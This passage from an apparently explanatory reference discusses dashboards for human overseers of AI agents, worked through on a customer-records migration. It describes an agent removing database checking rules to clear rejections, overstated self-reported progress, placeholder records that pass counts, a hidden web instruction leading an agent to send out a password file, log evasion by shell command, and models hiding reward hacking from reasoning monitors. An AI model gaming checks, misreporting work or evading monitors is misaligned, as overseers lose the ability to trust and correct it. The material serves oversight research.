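
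The ecological display did significantly better on six of seven comparisons. Hall, Shattuck and Bennett (2012), in *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control*, report the same count for experienced army officers. The two publications probably describe one experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Shattuck and Bennett had helped develop the display, and Shattuck supervised Hall's thesis, so the test was not independent.

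Hall tried to give both groups equivalent information, but people with the comparison display had to find the timeline and the alternative plans in a paper binder. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having everything on one screen.

The experiment is good evidence that an ecological display can help in intent-driven work, at least with the parts that people can count, such as vehicles, fuel and ammunition. It is weaker evidence about intentions, because the participants did not have to work out what the person giving the orders wanted. They received their mission in writing, and a written rule determined which plan to choose. In the desert, for example, the choice depended on which company first opened a lane through the enemy's obstacles.

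### Four kinds of constraint on an agent

Dividing the constraints on an agent's work into four kinds is more useful than dividing them into only hard and soft, because software can enforce some human decisions almost as strictly as physics would.

| Kind | Example from the blog job | Can a program detect a violation? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Comments at the start, plus those added, minus those deleted, equal comments now | Yes, if the counts come from independent sources | Nobody; the relation holds by definition |
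| Software limit | A $50 cap on what the agent spends on AI models | Yes, and the software should also block it | Whoever sets the limit |
| Breakable rule | Commenters' email addresses must not leave the company's servers | Only in clear cases | The company, its lawyers and ultimately a court |
| Interpretation | What "keep the site working" includes | No, though it can collect evidence | The person who asked, perhaps only after seeing the result |

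A display could mislead the overseer about each of them in a different way.

**Arithmetic.** Suppose the new database starts empty, the log records 8,400 comments added and none deleted, and a count finds 8,150. Either 250 comments have disappeared or one of the figures is wrong, just as a gap in the mass balance means a leak or a faulty meter. But if the agent skips 250 comments because it classes them as spam, the log records 8,150 added, which matches the count. The owner decides whether the new database must contain everything in the old one, so a display that compares the two databases' totals should label that requirement as the owner's decision rather than a rule of arithmetic. The comparison would also miss comments attached to the wrong posts, because they don't change the totals.

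A software limit may cover less than its label suggests. Suppose an agent has a $50 spending cap that covers only AI models. It has spent $38 on models and has also run a rented server for 30 hours at $4 an hour. The display shows spending below the cap, but the total bill is $158. The documented limit may also differ from the real one, as it did when Anthropic's tests had an internet connection that nobody knew about.

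An agent can break a rule against sharing email addresses. A program can search outgoing data for them, but it may miss an address in a screenshot and flag one that a commenter asked the company to send. A green tick would therefore apply only to the part of the rule that the program checks.

Showing the reason for a rule beside it may help. Rasmussen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Typically 13 per cent chose correctly when the rule was about letters and numbers, compared with 70 per cent when the same logical problem was about whether a supervisor had signed bills over $50. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that the familiar context let people reason from the rule's purpose. Judging an agent is much harder than solving a card puzzle, but an overseer who can see that the email rule protects privacy should be better able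 to recognise a reasonable exception.

A display would do better to show the evidence for an interpretation, such as whether old links still work, and leave the judgement to the overseer. The worst option would be to give the interpretation a score. A label like "Purpose achieved: 92%" makes a guess look like a measurement, and if the agent supplied the figure, it is self-report.

### Missed purposes, conflicts and changes of goal

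Code can pass every test and still fail to serve its purpose. Suppose the agent copies all the comments but loses the record of which comment replies to which. The pages load and the totals match, but readers can no longer follow the conversations. If the analyst included readable conversations among the blog's purposes, the means-ends links lead down to the reply records. The display can then check those records or show that nothing is checking them, which a list of passed tests would not show. The display will not show the fault if the analyst also forgot about conversations.

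A display can show a conflict between two legitimate purposes more easily than it can resolve one. Blocking new comments for 20 minutes would give the agent a stable set to copy, but part of the site would stop working. If comments arrive at 45 an hour, leaving commenting open during that time would put about 15 at risk of being missed. If the display shows both effects, the owner may think of a third option, such as copying the late comments afterwards. Combining the effects into one score would be a mistake, because whoever chose the weights would have made the owner's decision. If the agent has already chosen, the overseer needs to see that too, because a successful migration could hide that there was a choice.

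Changes of goal are a problem for any measure of progress. Suppose the agent has copied the oldest 6,000 of the 8,400 comments, so the display shows 71 per cent. The owner then decides to leave out the 3,000 comments that are more than five years old. The agent has now copied 3,000 of the 5,400 comments still wanted, or 56 per cent, and has 3,000 others to delete. If the target were not updated, the display would reach 100 per cent only if the agent copied all 8,400 comments, including those the owner had decided to leave out. The agent did nothing wrong, so the display should show when the goal changed and who changed it.

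Chalmers and colleagues dealt with changing missions by giving the frigate general purposes that could apply to many missions, such as surviving and controlling an area of sea. Similarly, the blog's purpose could be to provide readers with the content its owner wants to make available. That purpose stays the same when the goal changes, but a program can't measure progress towards it until the owner specifies the content.

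Rules can also outlast the goals behind them. Rasmussen and colleagues observe that in stable conditions, people replace high-level goals with standard rules of practice. On the blog job, a check that rejects any copy with fewer than 8,400 comments made sense at first, but would now reject the correct result. A person who followed the means-ends link up from the check would see that it served a goal the owner has abandoned.

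### Whether the measurable constraints are worth showing

A sceptic could accept all of this but object that the display shows the wrong things. On this view, a spending cap can be enforced without an abstraction hierarchy, and the most important failures are misunderstandings of what somebody wanted, which nobody can draw as a balance. Some evidence supports this objection. *Work Domain Analysis* questions whether analysts can usefully model systems whose users set their own goals. One of the developers in Park and colleagues' study found that a plan could not capture everything they intended, and the agent that used a single fly to represent a group passed its automatic check. But this evidence doesn't show how often misunderstandings cause serious failures compared with, say, missing records or excessive permissions.

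The best reply is that showing the measurable constraints gives people more time to think about the ones that can't be measured. An overseer who doesn't have to reconcile comment counts can consider whether the blog is what its owner wanted. Hall similarly argues that military commanders can reason about a situation in a more sophisticated way if a machine combines some of the information for them. The better results with the ecological display are consistent with this, but the experiment did not measure whether participants used any spare attention to question their mission or their orders.

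They might not have. Chalmers and colleagues cite research in which people relied on automated cues rather than seeking information themselves, and so made more errors. An overseer who sees that every balance holds and every limit is intact may conclude that the job is finished, or turn to other work, as several of the developers Park and colleagues studied did while their agents were running. The reply is therefore plausible only if the display also shows the unmeasured questions. For the blog, it could show "Can readers still follow the conversations?" beside the matching comment totals, and leave it open until the developer has read a few pages and answered it.

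## A dashboard for one agent, worked through

Suppose a company's agent is moving 1,200,000 customer records to a new database. The agent has 10 hours and $400, and it must not send customer data outside the company. An ecological display is more useful here than for a blog migration, because the company can't check the records by opening a few of them, as a developer could with a blog's pages. The display described here is an illustration invented for this reference, and nobody has tested it.

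The records sit in 20 tables, such as addresses, orders and contact preferences. They move in 120 batches of 10,000.

### The records system in five levels

The analyst first describes the records system and leaves the agent out.

| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Staff can serve every customer from the new database; the move takes at most 10 hours and $400; customer data stays inside the company |
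| Abstract function | Every record is accepted, rejected or waiting; money spent plus money left equals the budget; no customer data crosses the company's boundary; the company respects customers' wishes about contact |
| Generalized function | Reading, converting, checking and loading records; setting rejected records aside; looking up whom the company may contact |
| Physical function | Old and new databases, conversion program, queue of batches, reject table, servers, logins, firewall |
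| Physical form | The table and batch each record belongs to, and the server that holds it |

The analyst then shades the agent's share of the work. The agent reads, converts and loads the records with a program it wrote, and it chooses the order of the batches. The new database checks the records against 34 rules that the company set, such as "every address has a postcode". A person decides what to do with rejected records. The shading also reaches the abstract function level, because the agent can trade money for time by renting a faster server. If the logs showed the agent editing the checking rules, the analyst would also shade a function that the company had kept for itself.

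### The quantities on the screen

| Displayed quantity | Relation it must satisfy | Source of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Records accepted (A), rejected (R) and waiting (W) | A + R + W = 1,200,000 | Separate counts of the new database, the reject table and the queue, through a read-only login that the agent doesn't have |
| Contents of accepted records | Each matches its original after the agreed conversion | A checking program that compares the two databases |
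| Checking rules in force | All 34, unless the data's owner approves a change | The new database's log of changes to its structure |
| Time | Hours used + hours still needed ≤ 10 | A clock; W divided by the rate of acceptance |
| Money | Dollars spent + dollars still needed ≤ 400 | Usage records from the cloud and AI model providers |
| Outgoing connections | None, except to the approved AI model service | Firewall and proxy logs |
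| Text sent to the AI model | Contains no customer data | A program that searches a copy of the traffic |
| Agent's reported progress | None; for comparison only | The agent's latest message |

As with the reservoir's flow meters, the three counts have to be independent, so the number waiting must be read from the queue, not calculated from the other two.

The row about text sent to the model covers a leak that is easy to overlook. If the model runs on an outside provider's servers, anything the agent reads leaves the company. For example, if the new database rejects a record and its error message quotes the customer's name and address, those details leave as soon as the agent reads the message. The company could avoid this by letting the agent see only counts and error codes.

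The record balance is an established idea. Informatica, which sells software for moving data, describes "audit and balancing" tables as common practice in such projects. The hierarchy connects the balance to the purposes above it and the batches below it.

On the screen, the records form one bar inside a frame that represents 1,200,000 records. Accepted and rejected records fill the frame from the left and waiting records fill it from the right, so any white space between them represents missing records. In a frame 1,200 pixels wide, 10,000 missing records would leave a gap of only 10 pixels, so the display also shows the number missing.

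### Hour 4

Four hours into the job, the new database has accepted 700,000 records and rejected 20,000, and 470,000 are waiting.

700,000 + 20,000 + 470,000 = 1,190,000

So 10,000 records are unaccounted for. A batch in transit between the databases would also leave a gap, but only for a few minutes. This gap appeared 2 hours and 12 minutes into the job and is still there.

The agent reports that the job is 65 per cent done, but the accepted records are 58.3 per cent of the total. The agent counts tables and has marked 13 of the 20 as complete, but some tables hold far more records than others. The display puts the two figures side by side and labels the agent's figure as self-reported.

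The new database has accepted 175,000 records an hour, so the 470,000 waiting records should take another 2.7 hours. The agent has spent $180, or $45 an hour, so it should empty the queue at a total cost of about $301. That would leave 3.3 hours and $99 for repairs. If the new database keeps rejecting the same share of records, about 33,000 will need repair by the time the queue is empty.

The display plots time against money inside a box 10 hours wide and $400 high. The line so far runs from the bottom left corner to 4 hours and $180, and a dotted extension shows the forecast finish at 6.7 hours and $301, well inside the box. If the work continued past that point at the same hourly cost, the line would cross the top of the box at 8.9 hours, so the money would run out before the time. An overseer might not notice this from a clock and a spending total. To finish before the money runs out,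 the agent has to load at least 96,000 records an hour. The forecast assumes that the remaining tables are like the earlier ones, so the display should also show the loading rate over the last half hour.

The other constraints need little space. The display shows that all 34 checking rules are in force and that there have been no unapproved connections. It labels the text sent to the model "no customer data found" rather than "no customer data", because a search can miss some.

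The assigned goal stays at the top of the screen, in the words of the data's owner. Below it, in a different style, is the agent's stated goal: "Contact preferences complete. Loading orders." A combination of readings may show which goal the agent's behaviour serves, though no single reading does. Suppose rejected records fell from 20,000 to zero, accepted records rose to 720,000, and the number of checking rules fell from 34 to 31. The gap would be no larger and progress would rise to 60 per cent, but the agent would have eliminated the rejections by removing checks, which serves the goal of a clean report rather than usable records.

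### From the gap to a batch and a purpose

When the overseer selects the gap, the bar splits into 20 smaller bars, one for each table. Nineteen balance. The contact preferences table started with 80,000 records. The new database has accepted 69,000 of these and rejected 1,000, and none are waiting, so all 10,000 missing records belong to this table. The gap takes up an eighth of its bar.

Selecting that table shows its eight batches. Seven have a result for every record. Batch 41 has left the queue, but none of its records are in the new database or the reject table. The new database's log shows that the connection dropped while the batch was loading and that the database undid the incomplete write. The agent's program had counted the batch as loaded when it sent the records, without waiting for confirmation.

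The means-ends links also lead upward from the table. The company uses contact preferences to check whom it may contact, and it checks this to respect customers' wishes. If it switches off the old database and treats a missing preference as consent, it may send advertising to people who asked not to receive it. The 10,000 missing records may therefore matter more than the 20,000 rejected ones, which are at least listed for repair.

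The overseer doesn't have to stop the whole job. Reloading the batch should take less than four minutes and cost less than $3. The agent also has to correct its program, and the company should hold back its advertising until the table balances. If the analyst had left out customers' wishes, the display would still have shown the gap but given the overseer no reason to hurry.

### The same moment in a trace

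OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows how a trace looks in current monitoring software. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for monitoring data. The viewer draws a tree, with the agent's run at the top and a branch for each model call and tool use. The overseer can open a branch to see details such as which model the agent used and how many tokens (pieces of text) it processed.

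In the migration's trace, batch 41 would look like the other 72 loading steps, because the program finished without reporting an error. By default, the monitoring software leaves out the text of prompts and the details of tool calls, since these may be sensitive. If the company included them, the overseer could read the accurate message "10,000 records sent", but the trace would contain the new database's count only if the agent had requested it. Including the text might also copy customer data into the monitoring system.

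The trace is more useful than the display for explaining the error, but the display narrows the search from four hours of activity to one step. Once the overseer knows the batch and the time, they can open that step in the trace and see that the program counted records as it sent them.

### Readings available in 2026

Databases can supply the most useful readings. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a migration service that can compare each row in the old database with its counterpart in the new one. For each table, the service reports how many records are waiting to be checked, have failed the check or can't be compared. It also lists each failure with its table, the record's key and a type such as "MISSING_TARGET", so an engineer can find the record. The comparison can run as a separate task that moves no data, which keeps the checking independent of the agent.

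The comparison takes extra time and adds load to both databases. It cannot check records that keep changing or tables without a primary key, the field that identifies each record. It also has to allow for intended format changes, and AWS lets engineers write rules for these. If the agent wrote both the rules and the conversion program, it could make the same mistake in both.

Cockroach Labs' *Validation Strategy* describes a simpler check that compares only the number of rows, and a stricter one that compares checksums, which are short codes calculated from the contents. A row count would reveal the missing batch but not a changed telephone number.

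Some organisations may need similar readings for their auditors anyway. The US Government Accountability Office's audit manual for federal information systems (GAO, 2026) gives example controls in which databases log changes to data, data owners monitor changes to a database's structure, and managers periodically check that important records are complete and accurate.

The agent's own software mostly measures effort. Anthropic lists counters for tokens, cost, sessions, lines of code and tool decisions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's name, model, token use and errors. The assigned goal and the $400 limit could appear only in optional fields for instructions and messages, where a program would have to find them in ordinary text. The format may also change, since *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports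 that it had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

Logs from the agent's software can also miss actions. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentSight* that an agent can bypass these logs with a single shell command, an instruction typed directly to the operating system. Their tool monitors the agent from inside the operating system, which programs have to use to open files and network connections, and also reads the messages between the agent and its model. It slowed the agent by an average of 2.9 per cent across three programming tasks. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made the agent send a password file to an outside server, and the tool recorded the whole sequence.

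OpenTelemetry, a more established project, now offers a similar way to collect readings. In October 2026, it announced the first stable version of a tool that monitors Linux programs from outside, without changes to their code (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The tool recognises traffic to common databases and AI model services, but OpenTelemetry warns that the tool can't always recover details specific to an application, such as "business events". So the tool might record a command to the new database without showing whether a customer's preferences had arrived.

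The count of outgoing connections needs more than one log. AWS's *Determining your VPC's security requirements* notes that its standard network logs leave out host names, so an overseer may see an IP address without knowing whose it is. Microsoft's *Network Controls* describes three settings for an agent that maintains computer systems. Even the one for sensitive data lets some traffic take another route, so Microsoft recommends also checking firewall, proxy and other logs.

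Spending is easier to measure, although Anthropic's coding agent exports only an approximate cost and the official figure is the provider's bill. The display would also have to add the cost of rented servers.

So most of the readings for the migration display already exist. A company would still have to bring them together and add the relations, because none of these products would connect batch 41 to a customer who doesn't want advertising.

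### Research with no known total

Suppose the company instead asks the agent to find out why customers leave. The limits on time, money and data still apply, but nobody knows how many reasons there are.

A percentage would then mislead. If the agent has identified 21 possible reasons and investigated 12, it might report 57 per cent. If it then finds another 19, the figure falls to 30 per cent, even though the agent has learnt more. The display should instead show the number of reasons found, investigated and dropped. These numbers are still self-reported, because the agent decides what qualifies as a reason and when it has investigated one.

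Other readings can show that the agent is stuck. Zheng and colleagues gave the example of a research agent that kept repeating a web search with the same mistake and getting the same error. On a display, spending and the number of searches would keep rising while the number of different pages opened stayed the same. That pattern is a good reason to look at the trace, though it doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since an agent may need to reread a page.

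Two separate searches can sometimes provide an estimate of the missing total. Biologists use this method to count fish in a pond. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. Suppose one search finds 60 relevant customer complaints, another finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The estimated total is

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The searches have found 80 different complaints between them, so about 20 probably remain.

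The estimate depends on the searches being independent, but two runs of the same model may favour the same complaints. If the runs had 45 complaints in common, the estimated total would be only 67. Together they would have found 65 different complaints, so the overseer would conclude that the search was almost complete. A person or a different search tool should do the second search.

Even a complete set of complaints would not show that the agent had interpreted them correctly. For open-ended research, the display can help an overseer notice wasted effort and broken limits, but it helps much less in judging how close the agent is to the answer.

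### Several agents on one job

If six agents shared the work, the migration display would change little, because there would still be one set of records, but the traces would grow much faster. Zheng and colleagues recorded 3,153 events from six agents working on one software project, after their tool had combined related ones.

Errors by different agents can cancel out in a total. If one agent loses a batch and another loads a batch twice, the number of rows in the new database looks right, so the display has to count distinct record numbers instead of rows. Limits also need to account for combined spending, because six agents capped at $100 each could spend $600 without any agent exceeding its own limit. Each agent should also have its own login, so that the database's log shows which one wrote a record.

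Software projects are harder because the agents' work has to fit together. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent changing part of a program while another builds on the old version. Both make progress, but the combined program may not work.

Du and colleagues compared a single agent with several kinds of team in 360 runs. They grouped related tests into "contracts", which counted as complete only if every test passed on the shared version of the program. The single agent had the highest acceptance rate for its changes, 86 per cent, but completed only 8.2 per cent of the contracts. A team that turned lessons from its work into enforced rules had 81 per cent of its changes accepted and completed 19.8 per cent of the contracts. This shows why a display should measure the combined program as well as each agent's accepted changes. It doesn't show that teams are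 more efficient, because the team used about twice as many tokens.

Displays for teams of agents already exist, but they may model the team instead of its work. *FLOWFORGE* (Hao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents one for designing teams. Its three levels run from planning the task, to assigning agents, to adjusting each agent. A similar display of the migration would have the same weakness as Simões-Marques's map, because it would not show whether the contact preferences had arrived. Hao and colleagues also interviewed four experts, one of them an author of the paper. The experts said that a supervising agent was often not enough for complex tasks and that human oversight remained critical.

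### Who builds the model, and at what cost

Building the migration model takes knowledge from several people. A database administrator knows the tables, programs and logs, and the data's owner knows what the company uses the records for. Someone also has to know the method well enough to keep the agent's plan out of the model.

The cost would be hard to justify for a single job. Suppose the first model takes an analyst three days at $100 an hour, or $2,400, which is six times the agent's budget. If the company reuses the model for 40 migrations, the cost falls to $60 each, plus perhaps $100 for an hour's work to adapt it. That $160 is still 40 per cent of the agent's budget, so the model is worth building only if losing records, or checking them some other way, would cost more.

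How much of the model a company can reuse depends on the kind of work. Any migration needs the record balance and the limits on time, money and data, but the links from tables to purposes change with the database. A customer service desk has its own balance, because every request is answered, passed on or still waiting. A software project needs a model of the program, and somebody has to update that model as the agents change the program. For research, the company may be able to reuse little beyond the limits, since each question has its own standard of evidence.

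The connections to the agent's software also need maintenance. According to OpenTelemetry, engineers have to map each new agent framework's operations to the common format, test the mapping and update it when the framework changes. Readings from the databases require much less of this work because they stay the same when the company switches to another agent.

An AI system could probably draft part of the hierarchy by listing the tables, tracing how they depend on each other and suggesting balances. The purposes are harder, because a database contains customers' contact preferences but not necessarily the company's reasons for respecting them. The closest research is *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), which uses language models to simplify a detailed planning problem to suit a stated purpose. It describes this as a significant challenge, although language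 models have improved greatly since then. It also concerns models for planning actions, and an abstraction hierarchy leaves actions out.

If the same AI model drafts the work domain model and does the migration, it may treat contact preferences as unimportant settings and leave them out of both the migration and the display. The data's owner should therefore write the purposes before an AI system drafts the lower levels. The company can test the display on a copy of the system that contains invented customers. An engineer could delete a batch, switch off a checking rule and open a connection to a harmless outside server. If one of these actions doesn't change the display, the work domain model or its readings are incomplete.

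## What the display can show when readings or the agent's reports are wrong

The migration display depends on counts, logs and bills, any of which can be late, missing or false. Under the third premise, a display can get its readings without relying on the agent's word, but this is of little use if those readings mislead the overseer in some other way. Process plants have a similar problem. Their sensors drift and break, and because sensors cost money, a plant often has fewer than a designer would like.

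### Missing sensors and noisy sensors

Early work on ecological displays assumed that designers could measure every quantity they wanted to show. *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) tested that assumption on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators used either an ecological display or a conventional plant diagram that showed measurements as numbers. The ecological display calculated its higher-level information from dedicated sensors in some conditions and from measurements in more distant parts of the plant in others.

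Reising and the project's supervisor, Penelope Sanderson, found that operators diagnosed failures best when they had the ecological display and a full set of sensors. With a minimal set, diagnosis worsened much more on the ecological display than on the plant diagram and ended up slightly worse, though chance could explain that final difference. Even with distant sensors, the ecological display helped operators notice that something was wrong and reason about it in general terms, but their diagnoses were less accurate. Averaged over all conditions, neither display was better. Reising suggested adding an analysis of operators' activities to the design process, which fits Jamieson's later finding that petrochemical operators diagnosed faults better only when their ecological display included task information.

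A distant sensor could make a display misleading. Suppose the display needs the temperature of milk as it leaves a heater, but the nearest thermometer is 20 metres down the pipe. The designer can estimate the temperature at the heater by adding the usual temperature drop along the pipe to the reading. If the pipe's insulation falls off, the milk cools more than usual, so the estimate drops and the graphic shows a weak heater. An operator with a plain diagram would see the low reading at the thermometer's position and might suspect the pipe.

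Noise, meaning random fluctuation around the true value, seems to do less damage. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the noise in some of the physical sensors of DURESS III, a later version of the two-reservoir simulation. Participants with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than those with the comparison display at every level of noise, and their control was steadier, with fewer and shorter oscillations. The comparison display had a single indicator for each sensor, according to *Sensor Noise and Ecological Interface Design* (St-Cyr, 2006), a dissertation that probably describes the same work.

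This result is a little surprising, because noise should affect a balance more than a single reading. If an inflow of 10 and an outflow of 7 are each accurate to within 0.5, the difference between them could be anything from 2 to 4. But random errors go in both directions, so an operator who watches for a while can average them by eye, whereas the error from the missing insulation is constant and doesn't average out.

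The two sets of experiments also measured different things. St-Cyr and colleagues measured how well people controlled the plant, while the losses in Reising's experiments were in diagnosis. Sensor failures did not harm steady control in Reising's experiments either, whichever display people used. The findings suggest that an ecological display tolerates poor readings when people use it for control, but much less when they use it to find out what has gone wrong. Overseeing agents is mostly diagnosis, so Reising's results are more relevant.

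An ecological display may need more sensors than a conventional one, so a comparison can be unfair if only one display has the extra sensors. Jamieson, Ma and St-Cyr (2020) addressed this problem in *Benefits of Ecological Interfaces Under Equivalent Sensor Sets*. If the benefits remain when both displays have the same sensors, a company that oversees AI agents could benefit just by reorganising the logs it already keeps.

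Air traffic control is a closer parallel to overseeing an agent. Many aircraft work out their own position and broadcast it, while radar measures the position from the ground, so the broadcast is a kind of self-report. *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* describes an experiment in which automated advice combined reliable radar data with broadcasts that might be faulty. Controllers supervised the automation and intervened when its advice looked wrong. In complex traffic, a display with explicit means-ends links helped them find the faulty data behind the advice. Radar gave them a second measurement of position that the aircraft didn't control, and overseers of agents often lack an independent measurement like this.

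### The agent's reports as a reading

An overseer can treat an agent's reports as one more sensor, but the errors in them are likely to be systematic, and repeating a reading does not remove a systematic error. If a thermometer always reads two degrees high, the average of a hundred readings is also two degrees high. In the migration, the agent counted tables and reported 65 per cent progress when the new database had accepted 58.3 per cent of the records. Asking again would not have corrected the figure, because the agent would have counted tables each time.

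A constant error is easy to correct once somebody has measured it, but training can change the error in an agent's written reasoning, sometimes by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) had reached the model's written reasoning.

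*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent over the course of training, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

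The drop in open discussion looks worse when combined with the other figures. If the suspicious features track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by how often it wrote about hacking would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

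An agent's written reasoning, usually called its chain of thought (CoT), is still worth reading. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that a language model was much better at spotting reward hacking when it could read an agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. The comparison did not include independent readings of a work domain, so it doesn't show whether an overseer would learn more from reasoning than from a balance. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading the reasoning alongside other safety methods. They warn that this approach misses some misbehaviour and that its usefulness may be fragile.

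Models also differ in how much they disclose. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before taking a shortcut, while a model called Kimi did not. A company that has learnt to trust one agent's reasoning therefore has to work out whether it can trust the next agent's when it switches, but the count of records in the database means the same thing whichever agent loaded them.

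The evidence on whether models' written reasoning will remain useful for monitoring is mostly discouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little control over what their reasoning contained, which made it harder for them to hide anything there. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had strong control over its reasoning, and that nobody knew because the test did not exist when the model came out. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expected reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. It measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they control the reasoning they write. Models that are better at predicting text need less written reasoning, and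 some kinds of training increase their control over it. The paper acknowledges that both measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

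Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less useful, for example because of earlier training against a monitor. The method doesn't use a monitor as the judge, so it avoids the mistake in Google's run.

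Even a perfectly faithful report of the agent's reasoning shows only what the agent considered. It would not have shown that batch 41 was lost, because the agent had no reason to think anything was wrong.

### When a count is late or missing

Independent readings can mislead too, even when nobody has tampered with them. The new database accepts 175,000 records an hour, or about 14,583 every five minutes. If the display combines a current count of the queue with a five-minute-old count of accepted records, about 14,583 records will have left the queue without appearing as accepted. The delay alone would make more records seem missing than the 10,000 that are actually missing.

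A late count of the queue is more dangerous. The queue shrinks by 180,000 records an hour, including those the new database rejects. A late count still includes records that have since reached the new database, so the display counts them twice. A delay of 3 minutes and 20 seconds adds 10,000 records to the total, exactly enough to hide the missing batch, so the overseer would see a full bar.

The error equals the loading rate multiplied by the delay. For the display to reveal 1,000 missing records while the migration is running, the counts would have to be taken within about 20 seconds of one another. If the databases can't provide counts that close together, the display should show the age of each count and the largest gap the delay could explain.

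Pausing the loading would help tell the two causes apart, because the gap would close once the old count catches up unless a batch is missing. A five-minute pause would cost at most $3.75 at the current rate of spending, and the agent has hours to spare.

A missing reading can look like a good one. The migration display's count of unapproved connections should be zero, but it would also be zero if the firewall had stopped sending its logs. To check, the company could make a harmless test connection every ten minutes, which ought to appear in the logs. If it doesn't, the display should replace the zero with "no reading". It should do the same when a count has stopped updating, because a frozen count looks the same as a stable one.

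### When the count is right and the records are wrong

The record balance can hold even when some records are useless. Suppose one of the company's tables holds 200,000 customer accounts with balances that total $16 million. The agent's program cannot convert 10,000 of them, so it loads placeholder records with the right account numbers and a balance of zero. Every record is now accepted, rejected or waiting, and every account number is distinct, so the record balance holds.

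The money doesn't balance. If the affected accounts held the average of $80 each, the total in the new database is $800,000 too low. The display can show dollars with the same graphic it uses for records, with a frame that represents $16 million. The agent may not have meant to deceive anyone, since programmers often use default values to keep a program running, but the overseer can find the fault without knowing the agent's intent.

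A sum can also miss errors. It would not change if the program swapped two customers' balances, or if all the placeholder records replaced accounts that were already empty. Some tables, such as contact preferences, have no amounts to add up. For these preferences, the company could compare how many customers each database records as having refused advertising, which would reveal a program that had replaced refusals with blanks.

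Comparing every record with its original catches all of these errors, but a random sample is cheaper. If 10,000 of the 700,000 accepted records are placeholders, a sample of 300 has about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. The general formula is

chance of finding an error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of bad records and n is the size of the sample. Sampling is much weaker against rare errors. With only 100 placeholders among the 700,000 records, the same sample would find one about 4 per cent of the time. A company that cares about each individual customer has to compare every record eventually, although it can do so after the migration and before it switches off the old database.

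### Choosing readings that check one another

Comparing two readings is a useful check only if they can be wrong in different ways. Suppose a count and a sum each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 per cent of faults will be missed by both. But if both readings come from a summary table that the agent's program updates, one mistake in that program can make both wrong, so the second reading adds little.

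The overseer also needs enough relations to tell which reading is wrong. The record balance alone can show a gap of 10,000, but not whether the fault is in the queue, the reject table or the new database. Suppose the queue also logs each record it releases, separately from its count of records still waiting. At hour 4, the log shows 730,000 records released.

470,000 waiting + 730,000 released = 1,200,000

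700,000 accepted + 20,000 rejected = 720,000

The queue's figures agree with the starting total, so the problem is probably after the queue. The queue released 10,000 more records than the new database and the reject table together received. With this one extra reading, there is roughly half as much left to search.

The person who sets up the display has to check just as carefully that each reading is independent of the agent, by tracing it back to its origin and asking at every step whether the agent could write there. A separate login is not enough if the agent can edit the program that does the counting or the table where that program stores the result.

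Extra readings help only if somebody looks at them. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) studied people using a simulated machine with redundant instruments. As their title, *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, indicates, training left people poorly prepared for one of those instruments to fail. An overseer who has watched the record bar through 30 successful migrations may keep watching it when it is wrong. The dollar balance would therefore be better placed next to the record balance than on a separate page of backup readings. Overseers could also practise on migrations in which an instructor has falsified one of the counts.

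How far the third premise holds therefore depends on the work. For the migration, the company can get several independent readings for far less than it would cost to move the records again. For the research into why customers leave, a person reading the complaint may be the only independent check on whether the agent has understood it.

### Two goals behind one display

Even with accurate readings, a work domain display can't distinguish between agents that act identically but pursue different goals. Suppose two agents could do the migration, and one aims to give the company's staff usable records while the other aims to pass the company's checks. As long as correct work is also the surest way to pass the checks, the two agents may make exactly the same tool calls. The databases, logs and bills would then be the same, so even better graphics couldn't show which goal an agent was pursuing.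 The agents' written reasoning might reveal the difference, but only if it faithfully reflected how they chose their actions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test for this kind of difference. In training, an automated grader scores a model's work. Whenever the grader rewards the behaviour developers intended, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues what its developers intended. The test separates them by changing what a model believes about the grader.

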